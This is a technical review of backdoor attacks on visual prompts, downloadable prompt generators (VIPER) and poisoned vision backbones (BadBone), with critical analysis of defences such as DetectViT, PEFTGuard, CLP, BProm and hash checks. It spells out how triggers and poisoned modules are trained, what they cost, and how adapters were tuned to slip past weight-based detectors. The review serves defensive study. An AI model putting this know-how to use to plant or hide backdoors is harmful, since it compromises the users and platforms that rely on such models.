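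SABRE-FL examines image vectors instead of prompts, so this finding does not directly undermine it. ShadowFPT may even be easier to detect in one respect, because its patch is designed to move those vectors towards the target class. However, Khan, Chandio and Anwar trained the SABRE-FL detector on faint noise, not visible patches. Each client in the ShadowFPT experiments also had five classes that no other client had, the kind of uneven split that caused problems for SABRE-FL. Zhai and colleagues cite SABRE-FL but did not test it, so whether it would stop their attack is unknown.

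### What the recipient can check

Someone who receives only the final prompt cannot run SABRE-FL or FLAME, because both need information from individual clients. The recipient can ask the server's operator who took part and how the server screened them, but cannot confirm the answer from the averaged values.

Methods for checking prompts from a single provider could still help with federated prompts. An auditor could run CLIP-Inspector on the final model without knowing who had contributed to the prompt, but Jindal and colleagues did not test it in this setting. CLIP-Inspector found backdoors with several kinds of trigger, so a visible patch would not necessarily defeat it. A recipient with some labelled images could also try further training against a reconstructed trigger, though this is also untested on federated prompts.

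A client that takes part in training sees the prompt after every round and could keep old copies. Going back to one would probably not help much, because in Zhang, Zhao and colleagues' experiments the backdoor was already highly effective after 10 to 20 of the 100 rounds.

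## Prompt generators distributed as downloads, 2026

A prompt generator produces new prompt tokens for each image, unlike the visual prompts in the attacks so far, which stay the same for every image. Its maker can upload it as an add-on for a popular backbone, without training anything for individual customers or hosting a service.

In May 2026, Liu, Zhao and colleagues tested a backdoor in a downloadable prompt generator in *Exposing Functional Fusion*. Their attack, VIPER, begins when the attacker uploads the module to a public model-sharing platform such as Hugging Face and advertises it as an "accuracy-booster" or "ViT-optimizer". The user then plugs it into a clean vision transformer.

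The advertised benefit is plausible, because honest generators can raise accuracy. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Instance-aware Prompt Tuning*, trained a two-layer network that receives the image tokens and returns a mean μ and a spread σ. Each new prompt token is zσ + μ, where z is random noise. Combining these tokens with some fixed ones gave an average accuracy of 76.36% on VTAB-1k, compared with 69.43% for fixed tokens in every layer. Most of this gain came from a change in how the method passes prompt tokens from layer to layer, since it still averaged 75.03% without the per-image tokens. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Variational Autoencoder Prompt Tuning*, report an average gain of 2.0% over three benchmarks with a different generator.

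### How the malicious generator works

VIPER's generator has two fully connected layers and about 2.3 million parameters, less than 3% of the number in the ViT-Base backbone. It plugs into layers 3, 6 and 9 of the backbone's twelve. At each of these layers, it takes the backbone's current description of the image, h, and produces eight prompt tokens:

Δxₗ = g(hₗ₋₁),

where l is the layer and g is the generator. The next layer receives the image's own tokens with the eight new ones added. Because h already reflects the picture, the tokens for a picture with the trigger can be completely different from those for the same picture without it.

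The attacker trains the generator and the trigger together, using 16 images per class. The trigger is faint noise that changes no pixel by more than 4 steps out of 255. As with BadVisualPrompt's learned triggers, training alternates between adjusting the generator and adjusting the trigger. The training minimises the equally weighted sum of the ordinary loss and the attack loss.

### A real improvement on one task

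On ImageNet100, the backbone alone classified 86.16% of ordinary images correctly. Adding VIPER raised this to 91.44%, and the attack succeeded on every image with the trigger. The module added 0.06 milliseconds to a processing time of 5.16 milliseconds. A user who tested it on this task would find that it worked as promised.

The table gives clean accuracy on six datasets, in per cent. For the two middle columns, Liu and colleagues trained a backdoored prompt on each dataset separately. For the last column, they trained VIPER only on ImageNet100 and used it unchanged on the other datasets.

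| Dataset | Backbone alone | Fixed tokens with backdoor | VIPER, trained on this dataset | VIPER, trained on ImageNet100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet100 | 86.16 | 90.85 | 91.44 | 91.44 |
| Caltech101 (objects) | 94.10 | 90.50 | 93.28 | 93.56 |
| OxfordPets | 96.87 | 87.91 | 94.36 | 96.92 |
| Food101 | 90.97 | 76.56 | 89.95 | 88.68 |
| DTD (textures) | 59.78 | 70.39 | 75.23 | 57.97 |
| UCF101 (human actions) | 73.93 | 80.66 | 82.37 | 70.04 |

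The generator hardly made the attack stronger, since the average success rate was 99.92% with generated tokens and 99.90% with fixed ones. Its advantage was accuracy, which averaged 87.77% compared with 82.81%. (The paper's text gives 86.14% and 82.50%, but these figures do not match the rows of its own table.)

Liu and colleagues conclude that adapting the tokens to each picture is essential for accuracy, but the generator also has about 125 times as many values to train as eight fixed tokens at three layers, which would contain 18,432. The researchers did not train a generator without a backdoor, so their results do not show how much the backdoor reduces accuracy.

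The backbone alone did better than VIPER on objects, pets and food, even when VIPER had been trained on those datasets. This comparison combines two experiments that may have used different settings. On pets, the module trained on ImageNet100 did better than the one trained on pets, which would be strange if the settings were the same.

The transfer experiment gives a cleaner comparison. On the five datasets not used to train the module, average accuracy was 83.13% without the module and 81.43% with it. The module raised accuracy only on the pets dataset, by 0.05 percentage points. The attack still succeeded 99.96% of the time on average. Liu and colleagues do not explain which class of a new dataset they counted as the target, so it is unclear how much control an attacker would have over an unfamiliar list of classes.

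A user whose task differs from the attacker's may therefore acquire a backdoor without any gain in accuracy. Comparing accuracy with and without the module would reveal the lack of improvement, as it would for a pixel prompt for CLIP. The comparison would not protect a user whose task matches the attacker's, because the module does improve that user's accuracy.

### The claim of "functional fusion"

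According to Liu and colleagues, a user cannot remove VIPER's backdoor without losing the gain in accuracy, because the useful and malicious behaviour share the same small set of parameters. They call this sharing "functional fusion" and the defender's resulting choice a "hostage dilemma".

Their first piece of evidence comes from taking the trained generator apart. Of its weights, 94.49% were nearly zero, which left 5.51% active. They divided the active weights into a core, made up of the largest twentieth, and a periphery with the rest. The core contains about 6,300 weights, or 0.27% of the total. With only the core in place, accuracy was 91.10% and attack success 100%. With only the periphery, accuracy was 86.40% and attack success 1.52%. (The table labels both rows "ablation", which normally refers to the part removed, but the figures support the claim only if it refers to the part kept.)

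This is good evidence that both behaviours depend on the largest weights, but it does not show that they depend on the same ones. The researchers did not divide the core any further, so some of its 6,300 weights could serve mainly the attack and others mainly the ordinary task.

The second piece of evidence is that attack success stayed near 100% after 90% of the generator was pruned, whereas an attack using a LoRA adapter collapsed after 60% pruning. If the pruning removed the smallest weights first, as is usual, the result is unsurprising, because it would have removed only weights that were already nearly zero.

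The attack also survived when only the core was kept, which was in effect a much harsher pruning test. Deleting small weights therefore seems useless against VIPER, because so few weights have any effect. A defender could instead look for weights, whatever their size, that affect the attack more than they affect ordinary accuracy.

For the third test, Liu and colleagues briefly trained the module on images that contained the trigger and had random labels. Attack success fell from 100% to 0%, and clean accuracy fell from 91.44% to 2.52%. They take the fact that both collapsed together as proof that the two behaviours are inseparable.

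Training on random labels could also ruin an honest module, and the researchers did not test one for comparison. An image with the trigger looks almost exactly like the original, so this training also teaches the model wrong answers for ordinary images. If the training had only destroyed the useful part of the module, accuracy should have fallen to about 86%, the level of the backbone alone. It fell to 2.52%, which means that the retrained module was pushing the backbone toward wrong answers.

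Training on triggered images with correct labels would be a more informative test. Jindal and colleagues repaired text prompt generators for CLIP this way and hardly affected accuracy, so the two behaviours were largely separable in those generators. VIPER's generator may behave differently because it works on images and has a different structure, but the same repair would be an obvious thing to try.

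### A proof with two weak steps

Liu and colleagues also argue mathematically that fusion is inevitable. They replace the generator with a simpler linear model whose loss is

L(φ) = ‖Cφ − Y‖² + λ‖φ‖².

Here φ is the list of parameters, C describes how they affect the predictions on ordinary and triggered images, and Y contains the desired results. The constant λ sets the penalty for large parameters. The argument is that some combinations of parameters affect both kinds of image, and that training concentrates on these because they are the most efficient.

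One step of the proof assumes that training uses a combination more strongly when σ, which measures the combination's effect on the predictions, is larger. However, the solution contains the factor σ/(σ² + λ), which shrinks once σ exceeds √λ. With λ = 1, the factor is 0.5 at σ = 1 and about 0.1 at σ = 10.

Another step in the proof shows that deleting important parameters raises the total loss, which is the sum of the ordinary loss and the attack loss. This does not establish the proof's conclusion that both behaviours must get worse. The total would also rise if only the attack got worse, which is the result a defender wants.

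Even if fusion is real, the user can always delete the whole module and get the original model back, because VIPER never changes the backbone. Deleting it lowers accuracy on ImageNet100 by 5.28 percentage points. The drop could be larger on textures, where VIPER scored about 15 points above the backbone alone. But VIPER needed only 16 labelled images per class, so a user with that many images and a suitable GPU could train a clean replacement.

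### Checking images while the module runs

Neural Cleanse failed to find the backdoor on ImageNet100. The patterns it reconstructed were about the same size for every class, it flagged the wrong class, and its reconstructed trigger worked only 14.53% of the time. Liu and colleagues suggest two other defences, cleaning the model's internal features and inspecting what the generator does with each image, but they tested neither.

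In *DetectViT*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) propose a filter that examines a vision transformer's attention heads. Each layer has several heads, and each head determines how much information the classification token takes from each image patch. On ordinary images, the heads concentrate on different areas but to a similar degree. A visible patch added to the image can draw nearly all the heads to the same spot, while faint noise affects some heads much more than others.

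The filter therefore calculates two scores for each image. One is the average similarity between the heads' attention patterns, and the other is the variance of their entropies, which measures how much the heads differ in how concentrated their attention is. The filter takes the highest value of each score across all layers and rejects the image if either is more than three standard deviations above the average for 64 to 128 clean images. The clean images need not come from the user's task, and the calculation adds almost no delay.

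On a CLIP model with a backdoor in its own parameters, *DetectViT* caught every triggered image and rejected 0.17% of clean ones. Someone who runs a downloaded module can see the attention values and could use the *DetectViT* filter, but the tests did not include malicious prompts or generators. VIPER's noise trigger might produce the uneven pattern the filter detects. But VIPER acts through additional tokens, and the filter measures only attention to the image's own patches, so the filter might miss the attack.

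### Detectors that read a module's weights

A platform with thousands of uploads needs a way to detect backdoors without knowing each module's task or trigger. Most research on this problem concerns LoRA adapters for language models. In *PEFTGuard*, Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024) built a dataset of 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters and trained neural networks to distinguish them using only their weights. Accuracy was above 98% for every dataset and attack in their main test.

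Sun and colleagues also tested adapters for a ViT-Base that classifies CIFAR-10 images, with a small white square as the trigger, and reached 99.67% detection accuracy. This comes closest to a VIPER user's situation, but the detector examines changes to the backbone's attention matrices, and a prompt generator makes none. They tested no visual prompts, and their method needs a new detector whenever the size of its input changes.

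Detectors also transferred poorly between attacks. In 11 of 12 tests on attacks not used in training, accuracy was below 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. Training on three attacks at once and averaging several detectors raised accuracy on a fourth to 90–95%. A detector trained on ordinary LoRA adapters did no better than guessing on AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA.

Unlike the 2023 tests of prompt detectors, this study included attackers who tried to avoid detection. They had the detector's training data, built their own copy of the detector, and adjusted the adapter's weights until the copy classified the adapter as clean. In one version of the attack, every backdoored adapter got past the real detector. Clean accuracy stayed at 96.9%, but attack success fell from 99.9% to 45.5% on average. Sun and colleagues regard this drop as a considerable drawback for the attacker, though it matters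 less if the attacker can keep trying.

Two newer detectors use simple statistics. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) reduce each adapter to 20 numbers describing the size and shape of its changes to four attention matrices. Their detector correctly classified all 50 clean and all 50 backdoored test adapters for each of three language models. With only 50 backdoored examples per model, the true miss rate could be almost 6%. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume that the attacker does not know about the detector.

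*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) also reports perfect separation on one language model, using only the size of the weight changes. But size was among the least informative measures in experiments by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues. The signs of a backdoor apparently depend on the model and on how the adapters were trained, so a platform could not assume that either method would work on prompt generators.

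In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) tested a large language model as a more flexible reviewer. A script summarised a model's weight changes on one page, mainly by listing the words they affected most. The reviewer then compared this page with a description of what the changes were supposed to do. It flagged 40 of 47 small language models whose weights had been fully retrained with a backdoor, and 7 of 320 clean ones, but none of the 48 backdoored LoRA adapters. When it was instead given the adapters' effects on the model's outputs for six ordinary examples, it flagged 41 of them.

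An image classifier has no vocabulary to summarise in this way. A user could still compare its scores with and without a downloaded module, and check whether one class becomes more likely on many unrelated pictures. It is unknown whether VIPER would leave such a trace on images without the trigger. The platform could also train a detector on prompt generators themselves, as Huang and colleagues did for pixel prompts, but it would first have to produce benign and malicious examples for each design.

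### What model platforms scan for today

Hugging Face scans every file for malware each time someone uploads a change, according to its *Malware Scanning* documentation. Much of the risk comes from pickle, a common file format for model weights. A pickle file can run harmful code as soon as a user loads it, as *Pickle Scanning* explains. Hugging Face therefore shows which software components each file would import and advises people to load models from sources they trust.

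Several outside companies also scan model files. Two Hugging Face pages, both titled *Third-party scanner*, describe tools from JFrog, which analyses code found inside model files, and Protect AI, which looks for exploits in pickle and other formats. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* lists nine types of model file that the company's product checks for malicious code. VirusTotal (2025) announced that its results now appear next to files on Hugging Face. Cisco has extended its free ClamAV antivirus engine to detect unsafe loading in common model formats.

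These tools look for dangerous code, but VIPER's backdoor is in the numbers the generator uses, so the generator's code can be harmless. An attacker could store those numbers in the safetensors format, which, according to JFrog's *unveiling 3 zero day vulnerabilities in picklescan*, does not allow a file to run code. A scanner could correctly report such a file as free of malware, and the backdoor would still work.

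## Backbones that turn malicious once the user trains a prompt, 2026

A user who trains their own prompt avoids the malicious prompts and prompt generators described so far, but still needs a backbone. In their 2023 attack, Huang and colleagues assumed the backbone was clean because both sides could download it independently. In *BADBONE*, Yang, Wen and colleagues instead have the attacker supply the backbone, and the user then trains an honest prompt for it on clean images. According to the paper, the backdoor acts only when a learned prompt and the trigger are both present.

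The supplier also recommends a label mapping but has no influence over the prompt training. Yang and colleagues consider victims with little machine learning expertise, such as medical research institutes and app developers.

### Preparing for a prompt that does not exist yet

The backdoor has to work with a prompt that the user will train later, on images the supplier may never see. The supplier therefore collects similar images, called shadow data, and trains a stand-in prompt on them. But poisoning the backbone changes the prompt that training produces, and a different prompt may call for different poisoning. Yang and colleagues write this as two linked problems:

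w* = argmin L_prompt(M*, w), subject to M* = argmin L_poison(M, w).

Here w is the prompt and M is the backbone. Solving both exactly is too hard, so the supplier alternates between them. In the prompt phase, the supplier freezes the backbone and trains a prompt as the user would. In the poisoning phase, it keeps that prompt fixed and retrains the backbone. At the end, it discards the stand-in prompt and distributes only the backbone.

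On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, the attack success rate was 79.72% after one round and 97.64% after two. Two rounds took about 11.5 hours on a single A100, nearly all of it spent retraining the backbone. At $2 per GPU-hour, the attack would cost about $23.

The poisoning loss has three terms:

L_poison = γ·L_trigger + β·L_clean + α·L_original.

L_trigger is the loss on shadow images that carry both the prompt and the trigger and are labeled as the target class. L_clean is the loss on shadow images with the prompt and their true labels, which keeps the backbone useful for the user's task. L_original is the loss on ImageNet pictures, which preserves the backbone's original ability. The weights γ, β and α were all 1 in the main experiments.

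Yang and colleagues also trained versions without some of the terms. With the trigger term alone, the attack always succeeded, but accuracy was 10.48% on CIFAR-10 and 3.13% on ImageNet. About a tenth of CIFAR-10 images show automobiles, the target class, so the model was probably classifying almost every image as an automobile. Without the clean term, accuracy was 10.50% on CIFAR-10 and 66.54% on ImageNet. Without the ImageNet term, it was 86.02% on CIFAR-10 and 5.78% on ImageNet.

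### Results on three tasks

The trigger was a white 10 × 10 pixel square in the bottom right corner, covering about 0.2% of the image. The supplier had half of each task's training images as shadow data, and the user trained a border prompt on the other half. The table gives the results for ResNet-50 in per cent.

| Dataset | Attack success, clean backbone | Attack success, poisoned backbone | Task accuracy, clean backbone | Task accuracy, poisoned backbone | ImageNet accuracy, poisoned backbone |
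|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12.44 | 98.66 | 51.58 | 91.04 | 72.03 |
| SVHN | 22.96 | 99.19 | 57.91 | 93.16 | 71.90 |
| EuroSAT | 10.68 | 96.92 | 75.68 | 95.48 | 72.03 |

The clean backbone's accuracy on ImageNet was 76.15%. On CIFAR-10, the attack also succeeded 98.92% of the time with BiT-M and 92.47% with the ResNeXt trained on Instagram photographs. All of these backbones are convolutional networks. Yang and colleagues left CLIP to future work and did not test prompt tokens.

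In an untargeted version, the supplier only wants the answer to be wrong, so it labels each triggered image with the next class on the list. The poisoned ResNet-50 misclassified 94.88% of triggered CIFAR-10 images, compared with 49.20% for the clean one. Random wrong labels were less effective, causing 65.06% misclassification on ResNet-18 compared with 92.38% for the next-class rule, presumably because random labels give the model no pattern to learn.

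Using a different prompt shape from the supplier's gave the user little protection. On ResNet-18, the attack still succeeded 97.28% of the time when the supplier had prepared the backbone with a border prompt and the user trained a small patch in a fixed place.

BadBone's trigger can also be in the middle of the picture, where BadVisualPrompt's fixed trigger failed on convolutional backbones. A central trigger succeeded 99.04% of the time on ResNet-18, probably because BadBone's backbone, unlike a clean one, has learned the trigger. Central placement would make it easier to use a sticker on a real object as the trigger, although the experiments used only digital triggers.

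### Whether the backdoor really needs a prompt

To test whether the backdoor stays dormant without a prompt, Yang and colleagues put the trigger on ImageNet pictures and ran them through the backbones alone. The backbone poisoned for CIFAR-10 assigned 0.10% of them to the attacker's class, the same share as a clean backbone. That is the share expected if the trigger had no effect, because each of the 1,000 classes makes up 0.10% of the test pictures.

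The error rates from the same test are harder to believe, because each of the three backbones has the same rate in its clean and poisoned versions. Both versions of ResNet-50, for example, misclassified 24.16% of the triggered pictures. But the poisoned version misclassifies about 28% of ImageNet pictures without a trigger, so the trigger would have had to make it almost four percentage points more accurate. Yang and colleagues may have measured the clean models twice by mistake, in which case the 0.10% is unreliable too.

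The test also removed the prompt and replaced the CIFAR-10 images with ImageNet ones at the same time. A better test would have used triggered CIFAR-10 images without a prompt, but the paper reports no such result. The backdoor might still work on those images, because BadBone's training never directly teaches the backbone to ignore the trigger when there is no prompt. SWARM's training explicitly rewarded correct answers to triggered images while the switch was off, but BadBone's loss has no corresponding term.

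If the backdoor works without a prompt, the attack is no less harmful, but an auditor could look for it in the backbone before anyone trains a prompt.

### Signs that a user could notice

The poisoned backbone is much better at the user's task than a clean one. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, accuracy rises from 51.58% to 91.04%, because the poisoning phase also trains the backbone on correctly labelled images of the task. Most users would be pleased, but one who knew that Huang and colleagues had reached only 54.99% with a clean prompt for the same backbone might ask why their own accuracy was so high. The supplier could truthfully answer that it had fine-tuned the backbone on similar images, which an honest supplier might also do.

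The fall in ImageNet accuracy from 76.15% to 72.03% is a more useful sign. The drop is large enough for a user to detect, although Yang and colleagues consider the performance well preserved. On the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, the standard error is about 0.19 percentage points, so a 4.12-point drop could hardly be chance. Even 1,000 images would usually be enough, since the standard error would be about 1.3 points. The user only has to run the model, not train it, and compare the result with the official ResNet-50's public accuracy.

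This check works only if the supplier claims the backbone is a well-known model. If the supplier presents it as new or specially adapted, the user has no published figure to compare against. A supplier might also be able to reduce the drop by using more ImageNet data, since the experiments used only 50,000 of the 1.28 million training images.

### What the supplier has to know

The supplier needs to know the user's task but doesn't necessarily need the user's data. Yang and colleagues poisoned a ResNet-18 using STL-10, then trained the user's prompt on CIFAR-10, another collection of images of everyday objects. The attack success rate was 97.64%, the same to two decimal places as with shadow data from CIFAR-10 itself, which could be a coincidence or a copying error.

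With STL-10, task accuracy was 54.16%, almost the same as the clean backbone's 54.10%, so the suspicious improvement had disappeared. ImageNet accuracy still fell, from 69.76% to 66.37%. The user could therefore detect this version by comparing the backbone with the official one, but not by checking the prompt's accuracy.

Face images were a poor substitute. When the supplier used UTKFace, with the sex of the person as the label, the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 was 79.26%, but task accuracy was only 11.50%, too low for any user to accept. The success rate may not reflect the trigger, because a model this inaccurate could also be assigning most images without the trigger to the target class. Yang and colleagues do not report how often it did so.

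They argue that a supplier will often know the task because it helps the customer choose a suitable model. This is plausible for a consultant or a small vendor, but someone who uploads a backbone to a public platform would have to guess what people will use it for, and each backbone in the experiments was prepared for only one task.

The attack also depends on the label mapping. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it may work less well if the user ignores the recommended mapping, but they give no figures. The backdoor steers triggered images towards one ImageNet class, which the recommended mapping translates into "automobile". If the user's mapping assigns that class to birds, the trigger should produce "bird" instead. If the mapping does not use that class, the class's score is discarded and the targeted attack may fail.

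Iterative mapping might not help, because it relies on the backbone's predictions. A poisoned backbone has already learned to predict the supplier's chosen class for automobiles, so the method could arrive at the supplier's mapping by itself. A user could exclude all the ImageNet classes in the recommended mapping, but nobody appears to have tested this against BadBone.

### Six defences, and one that may have worked

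Yang and colleagues tried three detectors and three repair methods, and concluded that these defenses were largely ineffective. They ran the detectors on six CIFAR-10 models: a targeted and an untargeted version of each of three backbones.

Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs possible triggers, gave anomaly indices between 1.03 and 1.45 and so judged every model clean.

ABS (Artificial Brain Stimulation) also reconstructs triggers but first looks for suspicious neurons (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019, *ABS*). It changes the activation of one neuron at a time and checks the output. If a neuron strongly raises the score of one class whatever the picture shows, ABS tries to build a trigger that activates this neuron. It reports a backdoor if the trigger reliably changes the answers for pictures of other classes. In the paper's tests on 177 backdoored and 144 clean models, ABS usually detected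 more than 90% of the backdoors. However, it classified all six BadBone models as clean.

ABS assumes that stimulating a single neuron is enough to reveal the backdoor, and that the trigger sends pictures of every class to the same target. The untargeted BadBone models violate the second assumption, so three of the six misses are unsurprising. The targeted models could be hard to detect if their backdoor depends on several neurons at once, but Yang and colleagues did not investigate this.

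MNTD, which learns from example models, gave mixed results. Yang and colleagues trained 50 detectors on 400 example models and counted how many flagged each BadBone model. Only 2% flagged the targeted versions of ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, but 98% flagged the targeted BiT-M and all flagged the untargeted BiT-M. The paper does not report how many detectors flagged a clean BiT-M model, so they may have been reacting to an unfamiliar backbone instead of the backdoor.

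Yang and colleagues attribute the failures to the backdoor staying dormant unless both the prompt and the trigger are present. This does not explain why the detectors failed, because all three examined the backbone with the prompt in place. Only the trigger was missing, as it is when these methods inspect any backdoored model.

The repair methods changed the backbone before the user trained a prompt. NAD, which retrains a model on clean images, left the targeted attack on ResNet-50 at 99.10% and reduced task accuracy from 91.04% to 81.72%. The clean images came from ImageNet, so the retraining included no examples of the user's task with a prompt, which may be why the backdoor survived.

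D-BR was designed for a different situation. Chen, Wu and Wang (2022), in *Effective Backdoor Defense by Exploiting Sensitivity of Poisoned Samples*, consider a user who has unknowingly trained a model on a poisoned dataset. D-BR rotates and distorts each training image and measures how much the model's features change:

‖F(x) − F(τ(x))‖²,

where F gives the features and τ is the distortion. Images with a trigger usually change more. D-BR trains the model to forget the most sensitive images and to relearn the least sensitive ones. A BadBone user never receives the poisoned images, and Chen, Wu and Wang explicitly exclude attacks in which the attacker controls training. On a poisoned ResNet-18, D-BR failed to remove the backdoor and left task accuracy at 13.94%. Yang and colleagues do not specify which images they gave it, so this result reveals little about D-BR in its intended setting.

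CLP did better. It needs no images, only the backbone's weights. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, start from the observation that a small trigger has to cause a large change inside the network. A convolutional layer consists of channels, each of which responds to a particular pattern. CLP estimates how strongly each channel can amplify a change in its input, using a quantity σ computed from the channel's weights. It deletes a channel if

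σ > μ + u·s,

where μ and s are the average and standard deviation of σ within the layer, and u sets how unusual a channel must be. If μ is 1.0, s is 0.1 and u is 3, for example, CLP deletes every channel with σ above 1.3.

CLP removed the BadBone backdoor from ResNet-18, but task accuracy fell from 77.52% to 52.10%. Yang and colleagues count this as a failure because the model became much less useful. But a clean ResNet-18 reaches only 54.10% with a prompt, so the repaired backbone is just two percentage points worse than a clean one, and most of the lost accuracy was extra accuracy that came with the poisoning. Yang and colleagues report a starting accuracy of 85.88% elsewhere for the same backbone and task, and they don't explain the difference.

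The result is promising for a user who cannot obtain a clean copy, though it comes from one backbone and one task. Yang and colleagues do not report ImageNet accuracy after the repair, so the damage to other tasks is unknown. They also do not test CLP against an attacker who knows about it and keeps σ low during poisoning.

### Testing a backbone with a prompt for an unrelated task

BProm uses visual prompts to look for backdoors in a backbone, so it seems well suited to detecting this attack. Huang, Chen and colleagues argue that a backdoor distorts how a model separates its classes. Adding the trigger can move almost any picture into the target class, so that class borders all the others, which makes it harder for a prompt to adapt the model to a new, clean task. In one test, the prompted accuracy of CIFAR-10 models fell from 32.86% with one target class to 24.27% with two.

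Like MNTD, BProm trains a classifier on the class probabilities of clean and backdoored example models. But in BProm, the auditor first trains a prompt for every model, including the suspicious one, on the same unrelated dataset. With 20 ResNet-18 example models, the preparation took 4.8 hours on a consumer graphics card.

BProm's AUC was 1.0 for all eight kinds of backdoor in CIFAR-10 models and between 0.83 and 1.00 for ImageNet models, depending on the attack. Neither Huang, Chen and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues tested BProm on BadBone.

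Low accuracy would be a misleading sign of a malicious backbone if the auditor trained the prompt for the task the supplier had prepared for. A BadBone backbone can be far more accurate on that task than a clean one, so it might look especially trustworthy. The auditor would have to choose an unrelated task, as BProm is meant to do.

The UTKFace experiment suggests that this could work. With a prompt, a ResNet-18 poisoned for faces reached 11.50% on CIFAR-10, compared with 54.10% for a clean one, which is the kind of drop BProm is designed to detect. But this is a single result, and the supplier had retrained the backbone on a two-class task, which may have hurt its performance on a ten-class task regardless of the backdoor. A backbone fine-tuned on faces without a backdoor would be a useful comparison.

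BProm would probably be worse at detecting BadBone's untargeted version, whose next-class rule changes every class into a different one. Huang, Chen and colleagues report that BProm detects such backdoors less reliably because the attacker has more control over how they distort the model.

### Knowing where the backbone came from

For a user who wants a standard backbone, downloading the model from its original publisher is simpler than running any of these tests. The user can then compare the file's hash, a short string computed from its contents, with the publisher's. With a modern hash function, an attacker cannot realistically alter even one weight without changing the hash, so a match shows that the user has the publisher's file and not a version poisoned by a supplier.

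The user has to get the hash from a source the supplier does not control, because a supplier who offers a poisoned backbone can also publish its correct hash. The same problem arises if an attacker takes over the publisher's website and replaces both the file and the hash.

Users also can't tell from a matching hash how the publisher trained the model. The publisher could be dishonest or could have unknowingly used poisoned data. Liu, Lee and colleagues scanned 30 downloaded pre-trained models and found suspicious behaviour in at least one. This is a reason to scan models from public collections, although it does not prove that anyone had planted a backdoor. A large, well-known publisher is still a safer choice than an unknown supplier, since it has more to lose and many other people examine its models.

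For a backbone available from only one source, such as a small company that has adapted a model to medical scans, a hash only confirms that the file has not changed since the company released it. The user would have to trust the company or adapt the original model themselves.

Fine-tuning the whole backbone instead of training a prompt would not remove this need for trust. *Poison-then-Hide* (November 2026) describes a backdoor in a pre-trained image encoder that becomes active when the user fine-tunes the full model. The attacker simulates the user's fine-tuning in advance, much as BadBone simulates prompt training, and then suppresses the backdoor before releasing the encoder.
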